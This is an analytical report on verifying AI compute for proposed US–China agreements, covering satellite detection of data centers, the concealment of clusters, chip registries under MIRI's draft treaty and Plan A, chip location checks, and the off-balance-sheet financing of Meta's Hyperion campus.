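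In both cases someone already knew where to look and had a statement or permit to compare with the image. Khazna claimed more progress than it had made, while xAI had more turbines than its permits allowed. The xAI discrepancy is closer to what a compute monitor would want to catch, but it was at a well-known site. According to the study, images work better for following construction than for monitoring a finished data center, where little changes on the outside. Analysts also probably couldn't reliably pick out large data centers without already knowing their locations, the study says, because the buildings can look too generic.

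### How much of the world's AI compute the hub covers

Epoch AI estimates that its data center hub covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. In September, the estimate was 44% and the hub included 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The hub has since grown to at least 96 sites, with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW.

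Much of the other 54% is probably in ordinary buildings that Epoch AI's analysts haven't looked at yet, so it would be wrong to read it as hidden. The analysts put the largest sites first, cover the United States more fully than other countries and mostly leave out data centers that opened before 2024. An intelligence agency with more staff, better satellites and intercepted communications should find more. Still, a monitor that relied on the hub today would have no location for roughly half of the world's AI compute.

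The percentage depends on an estimate of the total amount of AI compute, which Epoch AI derives from chip sales. The same approach can show how many chips have no known owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. By number alone, 4.5 million chips would fill 45 clusters of 100,000. Most presumably do ordinary commercial work, but there are enough of them to include a substantial secret program.

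Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 MW go unnoticed and could add up to a significant amount of compute. If the developer in the running example splits its 100,000 H100s equally between two data centers, each site draws about 65 MW of IT power, as does the affiliate's site with 50,000 H100s. All three would fall below 100 MW, where the hub's coverage is weakest. Epoch AI plans to use satellite images more widely to find such sites.

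### Whether a frontier-scale site can stay hidden

Some proposals for international agreements assume that nobody could hide a data center large enough for frontier training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, comes close to this view. It argues that large data centers are visible from above, that their heat is distinctive, and that even public satellite images show the transmission lines serving industrial plants with similar power needs. Once monitors find a site with unusually high power use, inspectors can visit it.

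Physical signs provide strong evidence of a new data center built in the open. Cooling and other overheads typically add about 30% to IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. At that rate, 130 MW of IT power requires about 170 MW from the grid or a private plant, enough to supply roughly 170,000 American homes. Construction takes many months, and even free, low-resolution images show land clearing and large roofs. In Ajman, fenced construction yards were visible five months before Khazna announced the project.

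But none of these companies was trying to hide a data center, and most had announced theirs. The discoveries in Mississippi and Ohio are better evidence, because the analysts knew only the county or business park and had to search it for the buildings. A proper test would give analysts images of a large region, withhold all news and permits, and count how many known data centers they found and how many factories they mistook for data centers.

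High power consumption does not identify a data center either. Analysts can see the power lines that supply one, but other industries, such as aluminum smelting, need similar lines. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could disguise a data center as another energy-intensive facility. Even a confirmed data center may contain no AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites estimates that about 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 MW of capacity and that over 80% of data-center power went to work other than AI. AI has grown a great deal since, but inspectors who followed every power anomaly would still spend much of their time at ordinary facilities, some of which run classified government networks.

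Electricity records could narrow the list of possible sites. Wasil and colleagues suggest measuring consumption with devices on the grid or obtaining the grid's data through espionage, then estimating the number of computing operations from the energy used. They expect such rough measurements to reveal only large violations. A state that runs its own grid could also alter the records before sharing them.

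Heat is harder to falsify, and Wasil and colleagues regard infrared images as particularly promising because a concealed data center must still release its heat. Analysts have less practical experience with these images than with ordinary photographs. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is running, but a rival state would be unlikely to allow drones over a secret one. The Federation of American Scientists left thermal satellite images to future research, but it points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, which can distinguish details about 3.5 meters across and would probably show useful features of a building.

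#### Small sites and shared buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. That limit looks optimistic compared with the Federation's study, which concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy existing offices or industrial buildings and lack the usual features. Even if the 10 MW limit is right, a data center just under it, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, three times the EU's threshold.

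A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide such clusters if it had the chips. Developers may be able to train one model across many of these sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves, though they would also monitor data-center construction.

Some large buildings are also hard to assess from satellite images. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Undeclared chips could also sit in part of a declared data center, where the cooling and power lines would not arouse suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest checking building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, but this requires access to the plans and the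 site.

Clusters also become harder to detect by their power use as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing done per watt improves by about 60% a year. At that rate, work that takes 100,000 H100s and 130 MW of IT power would take about 32 MW after three years and 10 MW after about five and a half. A cheat would need the newest chips to benefit fully. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden capacity becomes unworkable sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring known ones.

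#### Underground and underwater sites

An underground site would hide its cooling units and data halls from ordinary satellite images, but the excavation, power supply and heat outlets might still be visible. A state could present the digging as mining or civil engineering. Teague and colleagues think an underground site would be much easier to maintain than one under the sea, but that an ordinary industrial building would be even easier to disguise.

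Researchers examined whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. They concluded that it is technically possible, but only for a well-resourced state willing to accept high costs and delays and to put concealment ahead of efficiency. The main obstacle is the hands-on maintenance that large training runs need. A working site would be difficult to detect by its heat, except in shallow, calm water, and only slightly easier to detect by its sound. Monitors would have a much better chance of finding it during construction and maintenance, by watching shipyards and specialized vessels. The researchers considered underwater sites a less likely route to evasion than underground or disguised ones, but not a negligible risk.

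#### Private power plants

A data center with its own power plant may not appear in a utility's records, but gas turbines have tall exhaust stacks and emit pollution. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) describes how NASA's TEMPO satellite instrument detected nitrogen oxides from the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2. The plant is in Mississippi, about 1.5 kilometers from the data center. TEMPO measures pollution over North America every hour, which let the researchers track the plant's emissions as they rose far above the levels its permit would suggest.

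Private generation can therefore create evidence as well as remove it. But Colossus 2 is an easy case because it is one of the largest data centers in the world, with a power demand of almost 1 GW, and the researchers knew where its plant was. Each TEMPO measurement covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometers, so a much smaller plant in an industrial district might not stand out. A nuclear or hydroelectric plant would emit no nitrogen oxides.

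On this evidence, a state would struggle to build a new site of several hundred megawatts without rivals noticing the construction. It could more easily hide the site's purpose, especially if it controlled the surrounding industry and could refuse inspections. The claim that frontier-scale sites cannot be hidden is weakest for capacity spread over smaller sites or placed in existing buildings. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites.

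### Who rents the chips and what they run

The cloud company's data center in the running example may already be in Epoch AI's hub, with an accurate estimate of its power. A satellite image of it would look the same if the cloud company leased the affiliate's 50,000 chips to a bank or used them itself. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis may not reveal who uses a data center or how much of it they use, because AI companies often keep their rental agreements secret.

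Ownership can be uncertain too. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another large site in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a building contains, it infers them from what the owner is likely to have bought. If it has the wrong owner, it may assume the wrong chips and misestimate the site's computing capacity, as the figures for Colossus 2 and Huawei's site illustrate.

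Images show even less about what the computers are doing, because the building and its cooling equipment look the same during training and inference. Moving fans show that a site is operating, but analysts can't measure their speed from an ordinary image. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, so even an accurate capacity figure overstates how much power a site normally uses. A continuous record from a power meter would show changes in demand, but a total for a whole campus would combine every customer's power use.

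Analysts can estimate a site's cost without knowing who paid for it. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a 130 MW data center costs about $4.9 billion, including about $3.4 billion for servers and networks. The building would look the same whoever paid for it, so a monitor would again need contracts or payment records to trace the money.

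## Chip registries in two proposed US–China agreements

A chip registry lists who holds each AI chip and where. It starts from factories' records of how many chips they made, and holders must update it when they sell, move or scrap one. Satellite images can't show which chips a building contains, but every chip in a secret data center came out of a factory. If the registry is accurate, a monitor can therefore tell how many chips are missing without knowing where to look for them.

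Two detailed proposals for an agreement between the United States and China depend on such a registry. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task) for decades if necessary. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends Plan A, which would let development continue slowly under joint control.

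### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, while smaller runs would remain unrestricted. MIRI offers both figures as examples. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Rahman lists the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the proposed limit. Companies could keep running existing models.

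To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the chips already in use. Under MIRI's draft, they would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits that one party demands because it suspects a violation. They would also track new chips from the factory onward.

Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so an ordinary computer owner would not exceed the limit by accident. A large data center could become a monitored facility in place, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into one. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to check what the chips were doing.

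The limit of 16 fits the training thresholds fairly well. Running at 40% of their peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s also support but which is less precise, would roughly halve these times. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore carry out a training run that needs approval, but a banned one would take years.

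The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because these would let developers get more from the compute they are allowed to use. MIRI believes its proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. It concedes that further AI advances would make the agreement less effective and that the political will for one does not yet exist.

### Plan A

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of Plan A but is not listed as a co-author, describes its rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and the data centers that house the chips would all have to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need further permission to resell chips. Data centers that train models would publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and have to be able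 to prove that they run the code they claim to run. Eventually, the chips would carry software that lets either government shut them down.

The plan is written as a story that runs from 2027 to 2040, and the agreement begins in 2029. *What Is AI 2040?*, a Japanese consultant's guide to the text, says that large data center owners and their suppliers publicly declare their major purchases and sales in the first year (Hamamoto, 2026). Analysts in many countries compare the lists, and each side inspects the other's sites. All new training stops during this year, but companies continue to run existing models.

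Declarations start with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year, they cover every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute (about 2,800 H100-equivalents in the scenario). Governments then allow training to resume under a shared ceiling on capabilities, which they raise together.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades | Slow development and delay superintelligence until 2040 |
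| Training | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed from 10²² | Paused in the first year, then allowed under a shared ceiling |
| Holdings covered | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Companies above 10,000 H100-equivalents at first, then above about 2,800 |
| Where chips must be | Monitored facilities, except for small clusters | Licensed data centers that both sides can inspect |

A company just below Plan A's later limit, with 2,800 H100-equivalents, could perform nearly 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about ten times what MIRI would allow anyone. This might not matter much under Plan A, because its licensed developers would have far more compute by then. MIRI's limit is fixed and very low, so its inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters.

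### The estimate that 98.5% of chips can be tracked

The most widely repeated figure for Plan A is its authors' estimate that they can track down 98.5% of existing chips, which Scott Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He refers readers to a supplement on covert projects for the method. He argues that most of the chips are in giant data centers and that the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest.

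Hamamoto checked the plan's text and attributes the 98.5% to Alexander. The nearest figure Hamamoto found is different and comes from the main scenario, in which each side becomes confident by the end of 2029 that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. At first, about 1% of compute sales can't be traced to a final location, mainly because smugglers kept no customer records and owners had already retired some chips. Inspectors later use satellite images to find half of this missing compute. To find the remaining 0.5%, both governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

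These percentages come from a story, not a trial. Alexander goes from tracking 98.5% of all chips to being confident that at least 98.5% of *China's* chips are in inspected sites, which doesn't follow because the denominators differ. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% is 300,000. If China holds all of those plus about 1 million known H100-equivalents, inspectors have located only about 77% of its compute.

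Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that about 99% of AI compute is in data centers large enough to declare, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Even if that is right, inspectors would need honest declarations or another way to find the buildings. The data centers listed in Epoch AI's public hub hold less than half of the world's AI compute, although governments with access to sales records should be able to find much more.

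### Stock accounting

To find out how many chips are missing, a monitor compares production with what inspectors have found:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips scrapped − chips located

This method resembles the "material unaccounted for" calculation in nuclear safeguards, but chip accounts start from factory output rather than a declared stock. The production total includes chips in secret data centers, so the method can reveal undeclared capacity, provided that total covers every factory.

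The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose factories have made 21 million H100-equivalents, owners have scrapped 1 million, and inspectors have located 19.7 million. That leaves

21,000,000 − 1,000,000 − 19,700,000 = 300,000

or 1.5% of the 20 million that should still exist. If one party held all 300,000 and ran them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of peak, they could perform

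300,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 10²⁷ FLOP

This is a thousand times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same chips would pass in about two and a half hours. About 290 H100-equivalents, or 0.0014% of the world's 20 million, could reach the limit in 100 days. Even an extremely successful stock count could not by itself enforce MIRI's ban, so the agreement would also depend heavily on whistleblowers, intelligence and limits on research.

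Plan A can tolerate more missing chips because it aims to keep any covert project far behind the licensed ones. Alexander reports Plan A's calculation that a state with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. He acknowledges that better chips and algorithms would eventually defeat any such agreement.

Even if the percentage of chips that are missing stays the same, their number grows with the total. If 0.001% of the scenario's compute is about 2,800 H100-equivalents, the total is about 280 million, fourteen times the 20 million in the example. The 0.5% that inspectors never find would then be 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Whether this is safe depends on what a fixed amount of compute can do by 2029 and on how far ahead the licensed developers are.

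#### Errors in each term

A small error in a large total can exceed the number of missing chips. If the production figure of 21 million were 2% too low, the true number of missing chips would be 720,000 instead of 300,000. Access to factory records should reduce this error, and production is concentrated enough for inspectors to watch. Hamamoto notes that most new AI chips come from a handful of factories in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China, and that a single Dutch company makes the lithography machines needed for frontier chips. A secret factory would therefore need equipment that is hard to obtain secretly.

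Inspectors would have to witness the destruction of scrapped chips or examine the remains. Otherwise, an owner could report 100,000 chips as destroyed and keep using them, and the accounts would undercount missing chips by 100,000. Inspectors would also need to record serial numbers or some other identifier at each site, so that an owner couldn't hide missing chips by moving others between visits and having them counted twice.

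Investigators can use the accounts to calculate how many chips are missing, but they need other evidence to learn who has them. Three hundred thousand missing chips could be in one state's hidden data centers, in thousands of small offices, or in landfills where nobody recorded them, so missing chips alone don't prove that a secret cluster exists.

### Smuggled chips and offshore rentals

An agreement signed now would start with much more uncertainty than 1.5%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of around 20 million. The five largest American owners, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, together held over 70%, so their records would be the quickest way to account for most of the world's chips.

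Outside estimates of even these holdings are rough. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own TPU chips amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range spans 1.4 million, more than four times the 300,000 missing chips in the hypothetical example. Google presumably knows the correct number, but a foreign inspector would need to see the records and check them against the machines.

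Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, or slightly more than 1 million H100-equivalents. The figure excludes chips smuggled into China and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled chips may be harder to register because inspectors may not know where they are, whereas rented chips may be in well-known data centers.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reports alone point to nearly 300,000. The range is about 1.5% to 8% of the 20 million worldwide, so even the lowest estimate would equal the entire 1.5% that Alexander expects to remain missing. Inspectors could reach his figure only if they found most of the smuggled chips or their holders declared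 them.

China would have reasons to declare some smuggled chips, especially if the agreement included an amnesty. Large clusters of these chips also need power and cooling, and some may already appear in satellite databases under the wrong chip type. But a state that intended to cheat would probably withhold the chips whose sales were most poorly documented, since these would be hardest to connect to it. Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled do not show how many of them inspectors would find.

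Renting creates few problems for counting chips, but it makes it hard to tell which country uses the compute. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China uses cloud services to get around export controls on AI chips. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, also involves leasing abroad. A registry that lists only owners would attribute such chips to the cloud company, and its Chinese customers would appear to have no compute.

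### Clusters below the registration limit

Rahman finds that a determined developer could spread frontier-scale training over many sites that each fall below the registration thresholds proposed so far, including MIRI's. He works at MIRI and recommends changing its draft. His result comes from a simulator, and he says it extrapolates well beyond published experiments. The largest published run he cites used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of MIRI's limit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralized run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Rahman is more confident that such training can pass the legal thresholds than he is in his exact figures for very large runs.

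His main change to the registry concerns memory. H100-equivalents measure speed, but a cluster's memory limits the size of the model it can hold, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman would require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in *either* respect. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the additional threshold is

16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes

In his simulation, this change raises the cost of a secret 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half and requires about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Ordinary research workstations with four to eight GPUs would stay below the threshold. Evasion would still be possible, but a developer would have to buy more equipment and involve more people.

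Rahman combines this threshold with three other measures. The table gives his judgments of how well each would work and how much it would burden everyone else.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes | Medium | Medium | Low |
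| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

A registry helps because distributed training is less efficient than training in one place and so needs more chips in total. Whistleblowers become more useful as the number of sites grows, since each site needs people to buy, install and repair its equipment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and Rahman would offer similar rewards for reports of unauthorized training. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill the Senate has passed, would reward people who report violations of chip export controls, but it covers smuggled chips and not how legally purchased chips are used.

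None of the four measures gets a "high" rating against a state. A government can threaten potential whistleblowers and instruct its officials to falsify the registry. Rahman therefore expects national intelligence agencies to remain part of any system.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors can confirm a registry entry by visiting the data center and counting the chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments could begin physical inspections immediately but would need access to the sites. As an alternative, they consider chips that can prove their location over a network.

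The proof uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time between question and answer sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, because the signal has to travel there and back. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least about 30 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server. Signals travel more slowly in optical fiber than light does in a vacuum, and the chip needs time to sign, so the true distance is usually well below the limit. With several servers, a monitor can narrow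 the location to the area where all the limits overlap.

Delay makes a chip look farther away than it is, but nobody can speed up the signal to make it look closer. A fast answer is therefore good evidence that something holding the secret key is nearby, while a slow answer could mean either a distant chip or a poor connection. Scher and Thiergart also warn that someone who extracts a chip's key could answer from the expected location while the chip is elsewhere. The method's security depends on how well the hardware protects the key, and a government with a good laboratory and thousands of chips to experiment on would be a serious opponent.

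If many chips stopped responding at once, the monitor would notice, even without knowing where they had gone. Rahman thinks location checks could largely prevent distributed training if a large enough share of chips were built with them. But today's chips lack the feature, and engineers can add it only to chips with suitable firmware, the built-in software that controls them. This gap will last as long as the installed chips remain useful. A developer could also combine older, unregistered chips with newer ones.

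The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on AI chips subject to export controls, in order to curb smuggling. It was not yet law in April 2026, when a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged Congress to pass it. The bill would help a future registry by putting location checks into new chips before any treaty existed. But it would not cover chips that Huawei makes and sells in China, where Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power. China would have to require an equivalent feature, and each side would want to examine the other's.

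### The surveillance objection

Alexander paraphrases several critics of Plan A as calling its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". They worry that a government would need sweeping powers to track every AI chip, and might go on to use those powers for other purposes.

Alexander replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies enter sales in a database. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes contributes to shortages, but it has not turned the country into a police state. He expects chip rules to raise prices by perhaps a few percent and to make chipmaking one of the most heavily regulated American industries. He also cites rules that the Trump administration adopted in January 2026, when it prepared to sell certain chips to China. These require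 chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and to show that those customers verify their own. He does not recall any of Plan A's critics objecting to these rules.

He cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could enlist secretly. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, the plan's options would include capping it or redesigning the chips so that they couldn't train AI. He concedes that the plan would limit freedom in another way, because after 2030 it would ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

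The comparison with medicines works best for factories and large data centers, where a few big companies would bear most of the paperwork. It is less reassuring about chips that are already missing. Alexander mentions that bans on cocaine led to police raids and street searches, and a government determined to find the last 1% of chips might also want to search private premises. Plan A's amnesty and cash rewards would reduce the pressure to do so. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would apply to many more universities and small companies, and its restrictions on research would require governments to interview scientists and gather intelligence on their work. Alexander's defense of Plan A doesn't cover those measures.

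Giving a foreign government the power to halt chips also goes beyond anything in the regulation of medicines. American companies would have to accept that Beijing could stop their data centers, and Chinese companies would face the same threat from Washington. As a cruder deterrent, the plan would also have each side build new data centers in a country where its rival could seize them or force their destruction, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. This deterrent also requires an accurate registry, because it works only on chips that are actually in those countries.

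Such terms would be very hard to negotiate. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. He cites the scenario's own estimates of a 3% to 15% chance that Plan A happens and about a 48% chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. A collapse would quickly make the registry less useful, because factories would keep producing chips that nobody added to it. If governments later revived the agreement, they would have to reconstruct the missing years from whatever sales records survived.

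### Owners, renters and lenders

In the running example, both registries would include the affiliate's 50,000 leased chips if the cloud company declared them honestly. Inspectors would see the chips in the cloud company's data center and subtract them from the number of missing chips. The lease hardly matters for MIRI's purposes, because nobody may use the chips for a banned training run and the site is under observation. Plan A's public records of training would also show a large run there, regardless of who ordered it.

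The developer's own total could still be wrong. The registration duties Alexander lists apply to those who make, buy or house chips, and the affiliate does none of these. To add the 50,000 chips to the developer's 100,000, a regulator would need the cloud company's leases and evidence of who controls the affiliate. The January rules could help where they apply by requiring the cloud company to know its customer, but the customer's name may not reveal its parent.

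Tracking finance is further from the registry's purpose. Public declarations of large purchases would show the buyer, the seller and perhaps the price. If a company set up solely to own a data center bought the chips, the registry would list that company as the owner. The accounts would not name the bank that lent it the money, because they track the production and movement of chips.

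## Meta's Hyperion data center and financing through separate companies

The registered owner of a data center may be a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to own and finance one project, even when an AI developer uses the entire facility. Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, has this arrangement, which is lawful and public. *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, an announcement by the state agency Opportunity Louisiana, gives the planned size as 5 gigawatts of IT capacity and describes Hyperion as Meta's largest AI training cluster. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that would power about 3.8 million H100s. Almost none of this information is on Meta's balance sheet, but a good deal of it is in the notes to its accounts.

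### Who owns, lends, leases and bears losses

In October 2025 Meta moved the project into a joint venture owned 80% by funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, and 20% by Meta. Meta (2025) announced a development cost of about $27 billion, which the owners pay in proportion to their shares. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and received about $3 billion back.

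The $27 billion covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure, but not chips, so Meta will presumably buy or rent servers separately. Epoch AI's standard costs are roughly $12 billion per gigawatt for the building and its power and cooling, and $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks. At those rates, $27 billion pays for about 2.25 gigawatts, and equipping it would cost another $59 billion. The venture's own accounts would then omit more than two-thirds of the cost of a working data center.

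Most of the venture's money is borrowed. A holding company called Beignet Investor, which owns the Blue Owl share, sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to a press report reproduced in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting* (2026). The buyers included PIMCO, a large bond investor. A Bloomberg report reposted on invest24 adds that investors put in about $2.5 billion of equity and that the vehicle, not Meta, is the borrower. The bonds exceed the roughly $21.6 billion that makes up Blue Owl's 80% share of the development cost, so an analyst could not infer the cost of the buildings from the size of the bond issue.

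Meta will rent the whole campus. According to Meta's quarterly report for the first three months of 2026, the leases start in 2029 and run for four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. The initial commitment is about $12.31 billion.

A tenant that can leave after four years is a risk for anyone who lends against buildings that should last for decades. Meta therefore guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. If it ends a lease, and certain other conditions are met, it pays any shortfall:

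payment = guaranteed value − market value

Suppose the campus cost $27 billion, the guaranteed value has fallen to $20 billion by the time Meta leaves, and the market value is $14 billion. Meta pays the $6 billion difference. The remaining loss of $7 billion falls on the venture's owners, including Meta with its 20%, and then on the bondholders if the owners' money runs out. If the campus is worth more than $20 billion, Meta pays nothing.

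Meta's actual guarantee starts at about $28 billion. Meta considers a payment improbable, so it has recorded no liability for it, but it discloses that the most it could lose on the venture was $45.99 billion as of March 31, 2026.

| Part of Meta's maximum exposure | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Value of its 20% stake | 2.37 |
| Initial lease commitments | 12.31 |
| Maximum guarantee | About 28 |
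| Future contributions to the venture (the remainder) | About 3.3 |

This worst-case total exceeds the cost of the campus because it adds four years' rent to the guarantee.

### Whose accounts include the venture

A company's published accounts cover the company itself and every other company it controls, which accountants call consolidation. Control usually means holding a majority of the votes. Votes are a poor guide to control for some companies, such as those with very little equity, and American rules treat these as "variable interest entities". Accountants must then identify a primary beneficiary, the party that directs the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and that also stands to bear significant losses or receive significant gains. The primary beneficiary puts all the entity's assets and debts on its own balance sheet, while the other parties show only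 their own stakes.

Meta's guarantee exposes it to significant losses, so whether it consolidates the venture depends on whether it directs the decisions that most affect the venture. Meta concluded that these are the decisions about remarketing the campus, which means negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Meta does not direct those decisions, so it does not consolidate the venture, although it manages the construction and will manage the property.

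There is a reasonable case for this view. Meta has committed to only four years, and most of the campus's useful life comes after that. But a new tenant is needed only if Meta chooses to leave, and Meta's guarantee would cover much of the loss if the search went badly. The press report calls Meta's claim debatable on other grounds, because Meta knows how to run AI data centers and Blue Owl is a financier.

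Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the accounting but listed the venture as a "critical audit matter" in its report on Meta's 2025 accounts. Auditors use this label for the judgments they found hardest. EY wrote that the audit was "especially challenging due to the significant judgment required" in deciding which activities matter most. The label does not mean that EY found an error or that Meta hid anything.

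This dispute matters less to someone monitoring compute than to an investor. Even if Blue Owl controls the venture for accounting purposes, Meta will occupy every building and decide what the chips there compute. A different accounting judgment would move billions of dollars of debt onto Meta's balance sheet but wouldn't change who could use the chips.

### From the balance sheet to the notes

Meta's balance sheet for March 2026 does not identify Hyperion. Meta's $2.37 billion stake in the venture is part of a $28.41 billion line for investments in private companies, and the venture's buildings and Beignet's bonds are absent. Any servers Meta buys for the site will be included only in the total for property and equipment. A note breaks down that total and lists $106 billion of servers and network equipment before depreciation, but does not give the number of chips or their locations.

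The notes and other documents add much more.

| Document | What it adds about Hyperion | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notes to Meta's accounts | A campus in Louisiana, its cost, Meta's 20%, the leases and the guarantee | Power capacity, chips, names of lenders |
| Public announcements | Hyperion's name and planned power, Blue Owl, PIMCO | Chips installed, most of the lenders |
| Bond documents | Probably the construction schedule, full lease terms and lenders' rights | What the chips compute |

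Beignet sold its bonds privately, so a monitor might have to ask the issuer, an investor or a rating agency for the last of these.

The notes can also reveal projects that a monitor doesn't yet know about. In March 2026 Meta decided to dispose of $1.48 billion of data center assets, mostly land and unfinished construction, by contributing them to a third party for joint development. This looks like the start of another similar arrangement. Meta also reports up to $5.79 billion of exposure to other variable interest entities that it does not consolidate, but does not name them there. A monitor with the power to ask questions could start with those two entries.

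### Checking the $1.5 trillion

Hyperion's leases are a small part of the lease commitments of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data center companies. Press reports put the total at $1.5 trillion. About $1 trillion of that is not yet on the companies' balance sheets, because American rules add a lease only when the landlord hands over the building. Until then, the company discloses the future payments in a note. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) gives the example of a lease signed in 2026 for a hall that opens in 2029, which stays in the notes for three years.

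Three counts covering the same five companies (Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle) can be used to check the claim. The rating agency Moody's (2026) published the earliest in a February report. Murugaboopathy compiled the filings again for Reuters in August (*AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*), and Sean did so in November.

| Count | Leases not yet started | Leases already on balance sheets |
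|---|---|---|
| Moody's, February 2026 | $662 billion | $307 billion |
| Murugaboopathy, August 2026 | $1.09 trillion | About $285 billion |
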